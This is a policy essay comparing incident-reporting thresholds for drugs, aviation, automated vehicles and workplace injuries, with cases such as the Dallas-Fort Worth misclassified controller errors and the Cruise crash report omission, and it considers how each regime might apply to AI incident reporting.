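The urgent US reports leave out serious reactions that are already on the label, so in 1985 the FDA also required companies to review these known reactions periodically and report any significant increase in their frequency within 15 working days. The aim was to detect changes in medical practice, such as doctors prescribing a drug at higher doses, to frailer patients or together with another drug that interacts with it.

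The 1985 definition compared the number of reports in one period with the number in an earlier period of equal length. FDA also planned guidance on adjusting for how much a drug was used, for instance by total prescriptions. By the 1990s, an increase counted if the adjusted number of reports was at least double that of the previous reporting interval.

FDA abolished the duty in 1997. According to FDA's *Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997), the reports had rarely prompted regulatory action, and in the few cases where they played a part, other required reports could have revealed the same problem. FDA also considered the rates unreliable because doctors left out many reactions or reported them months late. Companies estimated the number of patients from sales or production, though the delay between a sale and a patient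 taking the drug varied. The patient's underlying illness or another drug might also have caused a reported reaction.

Under-reporting makes a doubling test unreliable. If doctors go from reporting 6% of cases to reporting 12%, the measured rate doubles even though the number of injured patients stays the same. Both percentages are well within the range that Hazell and Shakir found across studies. A test that compares each interval only with the one before can also miss steady growth. A reaction that becomes 50% more common every quarter never doubles from one quarter to the next, but after a year it is about five times as common.

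FDA's decision is a warning about the rate triggers that Gomez and colleagues favour for AI, which also depend on reliable counts of harm and use, but it does not prove that every rate trigger will fail. The agency did not say how many of these reports it had received or how many problems they had helped to identify. Its finding that other reports "could have" revealed the problems does not show that they would have done so as quickly. It also planned for periodic reports to keep covering increases in known reactions, though more slowly. All five public comments supported the change and stressed the work it would save.

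Clinical trials provide better counts, because researchers know who took the drug and usually have a control group. The US rule on trial safety reports, 21 CFR 312.32, requires different evidence for different kinds of event. A single case is enough for an event that is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as a severe allergic swelling. One or more cases may be enough for an event that is otherwise uncommon in the people under study, such as a ruptured tendon. For events that are common in those people even without the drug, the company must compare groups in aggregate and report if the analysis indicates that the event is more frequent among those taking the drug. The company must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction above the rate listed in the trial's documents.

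Suppose that in a trial of elderly patients, 30 of the 2,000 people taking the drug have heart attacks, compared with 18 of the 2,000 on placebo. Nobody can tell which of the 30 heart attacks, if any, the drug caused. If the drug has no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The rule sets no level of statistical significance, so the company has to judge whether the comparison "indicates" a difference.

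Under the trial rule in the eCFR, the 15 days for reporting begin when the company determines that the information qualifies, so a company that takes three months to analyse its trial data may still report on time. For marketed drugs, the 15 days begin when the company first receives the information.

The EU has kept a rate-based reporting duty for medical devices. Article 88 of its Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable danger. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules.

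Under Article 88, the manufacturer compares the new rate with the frequency it said was foreseeable, over a period set out in the device's documentation. Because this baseline is fixed, a slow rise eventually becomes reportable, which was not the case under FDA's doubling test. But the manufacturer chooses the observation period and the statistical method in its own surveillance plan. If it predicts a high enough rate of minor failures, it may never have to report an increase. The authorities can assess a report themselves and require the manufacturer to act, but only after the manufacturer has submitted one.

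The increase needed for statistical significance also shrinks as use grows. If a device normally fails once in 1,000 uses, 10,000 uses should produce ten failures, and it would take 16, a 60% increase, to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A million uses should produce 1,000 failures, and about 1,053 would be significant, an increase of only 5%. A PRR threshold of 2 would miss that 5% increase. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, almost any real change would be statistically significant, so whether it had to be reported would depend mostly on the condition about benefits and risks.

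### Without a prescriber, a dose or sales figures

The duty to report a single serious case is the easiest part to transfer to AI because it needs no denominator, but someone must notice the harm and suspect the cause. In 2025, patients and consumers sent only 18% of the reports from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A chatbot has no prescriber who might report the harm, and a doctor who treats an overdose may never ask whether the dose came from a chatbot. The share of harms that go unreported could easily be higher than for medicines.

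The American rule also uses the drug's label to decide which reactions are unexpected. An AI developer could similarly publish a list of known failures, but a warning that a chatbot "may give inaccurate medical advice" would cover almost any bad medical advice. The drug rule treats a reaction as new if it is more severe or more specific than the label describes. An AI rule would need the same provision, or developers could reduce their urgent reports by writing broader warnings.

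Usage is sometimes easier to measure for AI than for medicines. The operator of a hosted chatbot has logs of every conversation, while a drug company has to estimate its number of patients from sales. A dose is harder to define for a chatbot, since one user may ask a single question and another may talk to it for hours every night. For models that people download and run themselves, nobody has a full record of use. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) could still be used for these models, because it needs only pooled complaints sorted into shared categories.

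But the ratio can miss a harm that all the compared products share, which is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. Suppose five chatbots all give the same dangerous advice, and it accounts for 3% of the complaints about each. Each chatbot then has a PRR of 1 compared with the other four, so none produces a signal. Drug databases cover thousands of substances, most of which don't cause any given reaction. An AI database would cover fewer products, some of them built on the same model, so analysts would need a different comparison, such as older systems or services that don't use AI.

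A chatbot may change every few weeks, which makes it unclear whether to count cases from different versions together. A drug's active substance, by contrast, stays the same for decades, and the US report form has fields for the product code and lot number. If six successive chatbot versions each produce two serious cases, analysts who count by version never reach the minimum of three, although twelve people have been harmed. If they combine all the versions, the safer record of earlier versions can hide a dangerous new one. A rule could require both counts, as long as every complaint records the version.

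For harms that are common even without AI, such as insomnia or distress, the closest model is the aggregate analysis used in clinical trials. An operator can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and compare them, which would provide the control group that FDA's old frequency reports lacked. But without access to health records, the operator would mostly be comparing complaints. Some proposals for AI complaints would use sequential tests, which check the data repeatedly as they arrive.

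## Aviation: accidents, near misses and risk scores

Aviation law, like drug law, can require a company to report a single injury, but the duty depends on what happened during a flight and how severe the injury was, not on whether anyone suspects a cause. US operators report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Aviation authorities also collect reports of events that injured nobody, and European authorities score them by how bad they could have been.

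### What counts as an accident

The eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an accident as an event in the operation of an aircraft that kills or seriously injures anyone, or substantially damages the aircraft. The event must happen between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time the last one leaves. The operator must notify the NTSB immediately and file a written report within ten days.

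| Term | What qualifies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal injury | Death within 30 days of the accident | Later deaths |
| Serious injury | More than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days; a broken bone; severe bleeding or damage to nerves, muscles or tendons; injury to an internal organ; second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5% of the body | Simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose |
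| Substantial damage | Damage that weakens the aircraft or affects how it flies, and would normally need major repair | Damage to one engine only, dented skin, and damage to tyres, flaps, brakes or wingtips, among others |

A harm threshold of one person is workable here because the definition of serious injury already excludes minor harm. One passenger's broken wrist makes an event an accident, even though bruises to thirty passengers would not. The evidence also comes from outside the airline, in X-rays of fractures and hospital records of how long patients stayed. The event begins with boarding and ends with leaving the aircraft. Two airlines with the same facts will therefore usually agree on whether an accident occurred, unlike the privacy officers who disagree about what counts as a data breach.

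Some of the cut-offs are arbitrary. A minor event can be classified as an accident because a hospital kept a passenger for 49 hours as a precaution. The 30-day limit on deaths affects whether an accident counts as fatal, but rarely whether the operator has to report it, because someone who dies on day 31 will almost always have had a serious injury already.

A low threshold also suits an industry in which disasters are rare. The *Annual Safety Review 2025* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) records three fatal airline accidents in Europe in 2024, with three deaths in total. EU airlines made over 7.7 million flights that year. A threshold of fifty deaths would have produced no European reports for 2024.

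The US rule also lists incidents that operators must report immediately even if nobody is injured. These include in-flight fires, flight control failures, crew members too ill to do their jobs, and airliners that land on a taxiway. A few items have numeric thresholds, such as the loss of more than half of certain cockpit displays.

One item covers damage to property other than the aircraft, with a threshold of $25,000. The operator measures the damage by the estimated cost of repair or, for a total loss, by the property's market value if that is lower. If falling debris destroys a $20,000 car, the damage to the car alone does not require a report. The rule doesn't adjust the threshold for inflation, so less serious damage gradually becomes reportable as prices rise.

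An operator must file a written report on a listed incident only if the NTSB asks for one. But the operator must preserve flight recordings, cockpit voice recordings and maintenance records, as it would after an accident, so investigators can still reconstruct an event that did no harm.

### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Because the near miss harmed no one, no harm threshold, however low, would have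 required anyone to report it.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the accident investigation standard of the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), now covers such cases and calls them serious incidents. *Definition of aviation accident, serious incident and incident*, from Singapore's Ministry of Transport, defines a serious incident as an incident whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident".

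EU Regulation 376/2014 makes reports mandatory for events that pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Estimating probability takes judgement, so a second regulation lists the events that people must report. Poralla (2026) explains in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* that the duty falls on individuals, including captains, maintenance staff, air traffic controllers and ground handlers. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their organisation then has up to 72 hours to send the report to the authority.

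A personal duty to report makes it harder for a company to keep its count low by not asking questions. The EU rules also protect people from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence or intentional acts.

The main American channel for reporting near misses is NASA's voluntary system, which opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, asked NASA to operate the system because it expected people to distrust one run by the agency that could punish them.

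People who report to NASA have limited protection. The FAA does not use their reports as evidence against them unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still put it on record, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of qualifications.

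NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It received 106,087 reports in 2023 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 266 from controllers. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month.

As with drug reactions, a rise in reports doesn't show that the danger has grown, but a single report may be enough to identify a confusing aeronautical chart.

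### Scoring what could have happened

Regulators receive so many reports that they have to decide which near misses to examine first. EU authorities use the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), which has applied since January 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires the ERCS score to reflect the risk of an event, not its actual outcome. An assessor works out the worst likely accident the event could have led to, and then how close the event came to causing it.

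The first part of the score is a letter for severity. The assessor chooses the type of accident, such as an airborne collision or a runway excursion, and estimates how many people it could have killed. X means more than 100, S means 20 to 100, M means 2 to 19, and I means one. E covers accidents that would only have injured people. The letter A is for events with no likelihood of an accident.

The second part is a number from 0 to 9 for the barriers that remained between the event and the accident. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* lists eight barriers in the order they would normally act, each with a fixed weight.

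| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| 4. Awareness and action by the people involved | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low energy, for accidents such as ground damage | 1 |

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to those of any later barriers that remained. Earlier barriers don't count, because they did not stop the event. A total of 0 gives a barrier score of 0, a total of 1 or 2 gives a score of 1, a total of 3 or 4 gives a score of 2, and so on up to a score of 9. A low score means the event came close to an accident.

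Suppose a controller puts two airliners, each with 150 people on board, on a collision course. A cockpit warning tells one crew to climb, and the aircraft pass safely. The potential accident is an airborne collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The warning system prevented the collision, which contributes 3 points. If the system had failed, a pilot might still have seen the other aircraft and turned away (1 point), or luck might have kept the aircraft apart (1 point). The low-energy barrier doesn't apply. The points total 5, which gives a barrier score of 3 and a final score of X3.

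If the warning system fails and a pilot swerves at the last second, only late recovery and luck count, so the total falls to 2 and the final score is X1.

Each score has a colour that shows urgency and a numerical value that can be added up to measure the risk of many events. The value is *W* × 10^−*b*, where *b* is the barrier score and *W* is 1,000,000 for X, 500,000 for S, 100,000 for M, 10,000 for I and 1,000 for E.

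| Event | People hurt | Score | Colour | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system prevents the collision | 0 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| Pilot swerves at the last second | 0 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |
| Turbulence breaks a flight attendant's ankle | 1 | E0 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| Pilot dies alone in a home-built aircraft | 1 | I0 | Red | 10,000 |

The swerve hurts nobody but scores a hundred times as high as the broken ankle and ten times as high as the death. Under the US trigger, however, the broken ankle is an accident, which the operator must report immediately. The swerve isn't a reportable incident, because the list includes near-collisions in the air only when a collision warning has gone off.

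The scheme depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. In the first example, an assessor who thought luck could not have kept the aircraft apart would get a total of 4 and a score of X2, which is red and worth ten times as much as X3. The regulation cites no accident data for the factor of ten, so the values are better for setting priorities than for estimating how many people will die.

A scheme built around catastrophe also barely accounts for widespread minor harm. Category E covers any number of injuries, as long as they aren't life-changing and no death was likely, so forty broken ankles on one flight would score the same as one.

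Authorities calculate ERCS scores after a report arrives, so the scores do not determine whether anyone has to report. Only authorities have to use the scheme. Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Sheme*, suggests using red and high yellow scores to find serious incidents that accident investigators might otherwise overlook. Some evidence suggests this could work. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that all five serious incidents involving European non-commercial business aircraft in 2017 received higher-risk scores, but five is a small number, and investigators had already identified these incidents as serious. EASA describes the method as still quite new, with limited data.

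### Errors that Dallas-Fort Worth left out

For years, managers at the radar facility for Dallas-Fort Worth kept operational errors out of the official count, even though the FAA defined these errors by distance, which looks harder to manipulate than a judgement about barriers. US controllers near an airport must normally keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In the 2000s the FAA recorded an operational error when a controller let aircraft get closer than 90% of both minimums (less than 2.7 miles and less than 900 feet). Radar measured both distances.

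The Transportation Department's inspector general, who is outside the FAA, investigated twice. The first investigation, which ended in 2005, found that since 1996 managers had taken controllers' word on whether they had made an error. Managers promised to replay the radar and voice recordings. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that they did so but misclassified the results.

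Between November 2005 and July 2007, managers misclassified 62 events. They attributed 39 to pilots alone and closed 23 as "non-events". Fifty-two were actually operational errors, and in the other ten, an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Fifteen of those operational errors were in the two most serious categories.

Three radar sensors covered the area, and their measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers often ignored the sensor that the controller had been using and chose one that showed enough separation. They also closed cases on the grounds that pilots and controllers had coordinated beforehand, even though the recordings showed that they had done so only afterwards.

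If an event was blamed on the pilot, it did not count as a controller error and the FAA did not rate its severity. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) describes two regional jets near Atlanta that came within about 3,300 feet of each other at the same altitude in July 2007. The FAA would have rated this event as serious if a controller had caused it, but nobody measured its severity because a pilot had flown the wrong way. The audit estimated that a third of the 478 comparable pilot errors that year would have fallen into the two most serious categories.

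Investigators found compelling evidence that the Dallas managers had intentionally misclassified errors. From March to July 2007, 25% of the errors the facility attributed to pilots (8 of 32) should have been classified as controller errors, compared with about 3% (14 of 533) at similar facilities. Regional safety staff had also told the managers that some of their classifications were plainly wrong.

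The investigators could not establish a motive, and found no evidence that FAA leaders had ordered the practice or that the pay system had encouraged it. But the facility had conflicts of interest. Its quality assurance manager reported to the managers whose errors he or she was supposed to count. The FAA also gave the facility a regional award in 2007, based partly on its number of errors.

The problem seems to have been local. The 2009 audit examined 372 events at other facilities and found only three that staff should have reported as controller errors or minor losses of separation. But it also found that airport-area facilities had no automatic detection and relied on controllers to report themselves. In Dallas, the FAA's safety office had stopped making unannounced visits in 2005. It asked the facility to assess itself, and managers reported "100% compliance".

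### What happened when computers began to count

The FAA then expanded automatic detection and let controllers report their own mistakes without penalty. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), reported operational errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. At Dallas-Fort Worth they rose from 84 to 143. In January 2012 the FAA moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices. Bellamy (2013), in *Incidents of Airplanes Flying Too Close Together Doubled in 2012*, reports that recorded losses of separation doubled to 4,394 that year, which the FAA attributed to automatic recording.

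Better detection doesn't explain the whole increase. High-altitude control centres had used automatic detection for years, and their errors still rose by 39% between 2009 and 2010. Another 147 errors were counted because the FAA withdrew a waiver in Southern California and reclassified landings it had previously allowed. A regulator that saw only the national total could not have told how much of the rise came from more errors, better detection or a changed definition.

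Automation also left people with important choices. Regional staff investigated only those alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required separation. Sixteen investigators replaced at least 300 people who had done the work part-time. The FAA reclassified 157 events at Charlotte, North Carolina, as non-events. Controllers there had cleared aircraft to use a runway while part of a disabled airliner was inside the runway's protected area, but senior officials judged that safety had not suffered.

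### Conditions that AI lacks

The inspector general could correct the Dallas count because the FAA had recordings of what the controllers and aircraft did. The FAA normally destroyed radar data after 45 days, so investigators could no longer check the managers' decision on one alleged event. A chatbot's logs don't show what happens after the conversation, and people who run models privately may keep no logs.

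Aviation regulators also have relatively few operators to supervise. EASA counted 623 holders of airline operating certificates in its member states in 2024, and an airline cannot legally carry passengers without one. By contrast, anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded AI model, so an AI regulator may not know who should be reporting.

The United States has no AI equivalent of the NTSB, a permanent investigator separate from both the industry and its regulator. That separation matters because regulators may avoid seeking reports that could damage their own reputations, as Wei and Heim point out. The FAA had a more direct conflict of interest in Dallas, where its own staff had made the errors.

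Aviation's definition of serious injury would be the easiest of its tools to adapt. An AI law could count anyone who spends more than 48 hours in hospital after following a chatbot's advice. But as with medicines, someone would first have to show that the advice caused the injury, whereas an airline knows which passengers were on a flight when they got hurt. Near misses would be harder to define, though some proposals would add them to AI laws. Air traffic control has a minimum distance between aircraft, but there is no comparable measure of how close a piece of bad advice came to injuring someone.

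## Automated cars: the US crash-reporting order

Since 2021 the United States has required incident reports for one kind of AI, the software that drives cars or helps people drive them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, created this requirement through Standing General Order 2021-01. A single crash can trigger a report, and the company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame.

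The order applies to companies that NHTSA names and has no size threshold. It covered 108 companies at the start, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. The list attached to the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as NVIDIA and Qualcomm. Car owners have no duty to report. If several companies share responsibility for a car, one report is enough unless they have different information.

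NHTSA already received reports of some deaths and injuries, but its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that these were inadequate because manufacturers sent them only quarterly, and only if someone had claimed or alleged a defect. The reports also did not identify which cars had automation.

### Which crashes count

The order distinguishes two kinds of system. Driver assistance (Level 2) controls both steering and speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals, while a Level 4 robotaxi can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

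A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Failed attempts to turn it on also count. If a driver switches off the assistance ten seconds before hitting a barrier, or the software hands back control at the last moment, the crash still qualifies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30 seconds as an allowance for the time a handover takes and for confusion about whether the person or the car is in control.

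The order uses this timing test instead of requiring a causal link. Companies therefore also report crashes that the software could not have prevented, such as when a speeding driver hits a stopped robotaxi, and NHTSA has to sort them out. The test works because a driving error usually causes a crash within seconds. A patient might follow a chatbot's advice for weeks before falling ill, so a similar test for chatbots would need a much longer window and would include many more coincidences.

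The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into someone else. Each crash is judged separately, so a company can't avoid a report by splitting a series of crashes with one cause into smaller incidents, and the order needs no grouping rule to prevent this. NHTSA still has to look for common causes across the reports.

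The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the allegation.

### The tiers and how they changed

The original order required reports of the more serious crashes within one day and an update on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). NHTSA has since amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The third took effect on 16 June 2025.

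| Most serious result of the crash | From 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed, automated driving | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed, driver assistance | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with exceptions below $1,000 |
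| Other property damage, driver assistance | No report | No report | No report |

Most of these triggers are events that a car's sensors or a bystander can observe. A trip to hospital is enough, so nobody has to diagnose an injury or wait to see whether a hospital stay exceeds 48 hours, as they would under the aviation rule. This makes the triggers somewhat imprecise, because a precautionary hospital visit requires a five-day report but a crash after which someone goes home with an undiagnosed concussion may not.

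The $1,000 threshold matters mainly when someone else hits the automated car, because minor damage remains reportable if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. A company must report a robotaxi that backs into a post and does $50 of damage, but not a crash in which another car bumps the robotaxi and does $900 of damage. NHTSA applies stricter rules to automated driving than to driver assistance because the software performs the whole driving task. A driver-assistance car could hit a barrier, sustain $30,000 of damage and be towed away without any report, provided that no airbag deployed and nobody died or went to hospital.

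### What the 2025 change removed

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. The agency lost little information from these changes. It lost more by narrowing the reporting triggers, which excluded two groups of crashes: driver-assistance crashes that had qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated car.

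NHTSA says it designed the second exclusion to filter out crashes in which the automated car was stationary, but the wording also covers moving cars. Suppose a software update makes robotaxis brake for shadows, and the drivers behind run into them 200 times. If each crash does less than $1,000 of damage and has no more serious result, the order does not require the company to report any of them, even though together they would be good evidence of a defect.

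NHTSA answers that "fender bender" reports have been less likely to lead to useful action, and that it also reads consumer complaints and news reports. Manufacturers have a separate duty to report safety defects, but that helps only once a manufacturer recognises the defect, whereas crash reports let NHTSA find it itself. NHTSA has reviewed thousands of reports, which gives its judgement some weight, but those reports involved earlier software and smaller fleets.

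NHTSA has not published a direct comparison of how many crashes companies reported before and after the change. It publishes the individual reports in separate files for each period and estimates the yearly numbers under the new rules.

| Expected reports a year | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| First reports within five days | 3,704 | 2,810 |
| First reports due monthly | None | 2,615 |
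| Updates | 333 | 112 |

The driver-assistance estimate is consistent with what the agency has received since the change. NHTSA also expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319 under the previous version. Much of that 39% reduction came from eliminating duplicate reports, updates and empty monthly forms, so it does not show what share of crashes are no longer reported. Comparing the raw files would have a similar problem, and the number of automated cars on the road also changed.

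The regulator's workload is small. NHTSA says most reports take an analyst about 15 minutes to review. At that rate, the 9,129 expected first reports would take about 2,300 hours, a little more than one person's working year, though some reports take far longer and investigations add more time. A threshold of one hospital trip is therefore manageable for this industry. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users could generate many more reports, each harder to assess.

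The order does not cover near misses. In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to include them, along with cases in which the automation avoided a collision, but it refused because of the extra burden. Its investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise suggests how many there might be. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it noted that Cruise had identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, of which five involved a collision. The order's crash trigger would have captured none of the others, though many of them may have posed little danger.

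### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against ranking carmakers by their total number of public crash reports, mainly because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another reports 12 in 2 million. The first has five times as many crashes but a third of the crash rate, at two per million miles compared with six. Even these rates would be misleading if one company drove on motorways and the other in city centres.

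Differences in how makers learn of crashes also distort the counts. Some cars send data to their maker almost immediately after a crash, while other makers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and may not know that driver assistance was on unless the owner mentions it. If two makers each have 200 reportable crashes, the one with remote data links might hear of 190 and the other of 40. The first would then appear almost five times as dangerous. Adjusting for mileage would not correct this. Because makers must report only the crashes they know about, they also have some reason not to improve their data collection.

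Reports on automated driving and driver assistance are also hard to compare. NHTSA expects more reports from automated driving, although driver assistance is already in millions of cars. Nearly half of the automated-driving reports fall in the monthly tier, which doesn't exist for driver assistance. Robotaxis also tend to have more sensors and better data links than cars with driver assistance. Companies have sometimes put a system in the wrong category, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

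A manufacturer with good data links can still report crashes late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA opened an audit to find the cause of the delays.

NHTSA has declined to add a mileage reporting requirement to the order. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and says it can request mileage when it investigates. A raw crash count can be enough for early warning, since two similar crashes may reveal a fault regardless of the fleet's size. But without mileage, neither NHTSA nor the public can tell from the order's data whether crashes are rising because of worse software or more driving.

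### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The trigger worked as intended. The duty to report depended only on whether the system was on and what the crash involved, so Cruise had to report within a day and did so. Under a law that covered only harm caused by AI, Cruise could have argued that the human driver was responsible.

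The report left out the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the case in September 2024, the form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended with the car's first stop. The ten-day report on 11 October also omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in an updated report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports.

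On 3 October, however, before it filed the first report, Cruise had given NHTSA a video that included the dragging. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes the agency as saying it discovered the omission after viewing video it had requested. Radar data similarly exposed the misclassified errors in Dallas. A regulator that had received only the form would have known that a car hit a pedestrian, but not about the dragging that made this crash unusual.

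Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. The current order allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that daily rate, two reports left incomplete for 31 and 23 days would cost about $1.5 million, but the parties did not explain in the consent order how they reached their figure. Cruise also had to send NHTSA regular reports on its software updates, traffic violations, safety measures and miles driven in each zip code. NHTSA does not collect mileage under its general order, but it can evidently obtain it, at least through a consent order.

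Cruise also faced larger consequences. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*, reports that California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver and that the company recalled all 950 of its cars. Cruise later ceased operations. While reviewing its earlier reports for the settlement, it had added missing details to four more reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injury.

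In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports. NHTSA refused because verification would delay the reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. That is reasonable for a first report, but it makes access to the underlying recordings more important. The public is less able than NHTSA to check a report, because companies can ask the agency to keep confidential the narrative, the section where Cruise left out the dragging.

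### What may replace the order

The current version expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged while it prepares a permanent regulation. It also asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval for the data collection, last granted for three years in March 2023. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number.

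Congress could replace the order for automated vehicles sooner. Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that would create a national crash repository and stop states from demanding the same reports. According to a summary by the website PolicyRisk, manufacturers would report crashes within 30 days, or within 10 days of learning about them, and would report each quarter how many miles were driven with the system on. Brooks (2026), testifying on the draft for the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, objected that it required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and let manufacturers hide details.

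In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the responsible House committee would agree on a broad bill. A separate transport bill with rules for automated commercial vehicles had passed another House committee 62 to 2. If the SELF DRIVE Act became law as PolicyRisk describes it, regulators could finally use mileage reports to calculate each company's crash rate, but the reports would end after five years unless the government renewed them.

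## Workplace injuries and cash deposits: behaviour around a threshold

A single trip to hospital triggers a report under the crash order. Until 2015, most American employers had to report an accident promptly only if it killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, then lowered the hospitalisation threshold to one worker, so the reports it received before and after the change can be compared.

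### From three hospitalisations to one

| Period | Non-fatal injuries to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1994 | Five or more workers in hospital | 48 hours |
| 1994 to 2014 | Three or more workers in hospital | 8 hours |
| Since 2015 | One worker in hospital, an amputation or the loss of an eye | 24 hours |

Under the old rule, OSHA received 14 reports of incidents with three or more hospitalisations in fiscal year 2010 (OSHA, 2014). Employers filed 10,388 severe injury reports under the new rule in 2015, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations, according to *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016) by Michaels, who ran the agency at the time. Each of the 14 earlier reports covered at least three people, but counting people instead of reports would barely narrow the gap. The number of severe injury reports has stayed near the 2015 level, with 9,034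 in OSHA's *2024 Annual Report*.

Serious accidents at work usually injure one person at a time, so under a threshold of three people per accident, nearly all of them went unreported. Within six weeks at one food factory in Georgia, a worker lost a finger, another lost a hand and a third went to hospital with burns and cuts. The factory would have had nothing to report under the old rule, which applied to each accident separately. Michaels writes that inspectors investigating a death had too often found a history of serious injuries at the same workplace.

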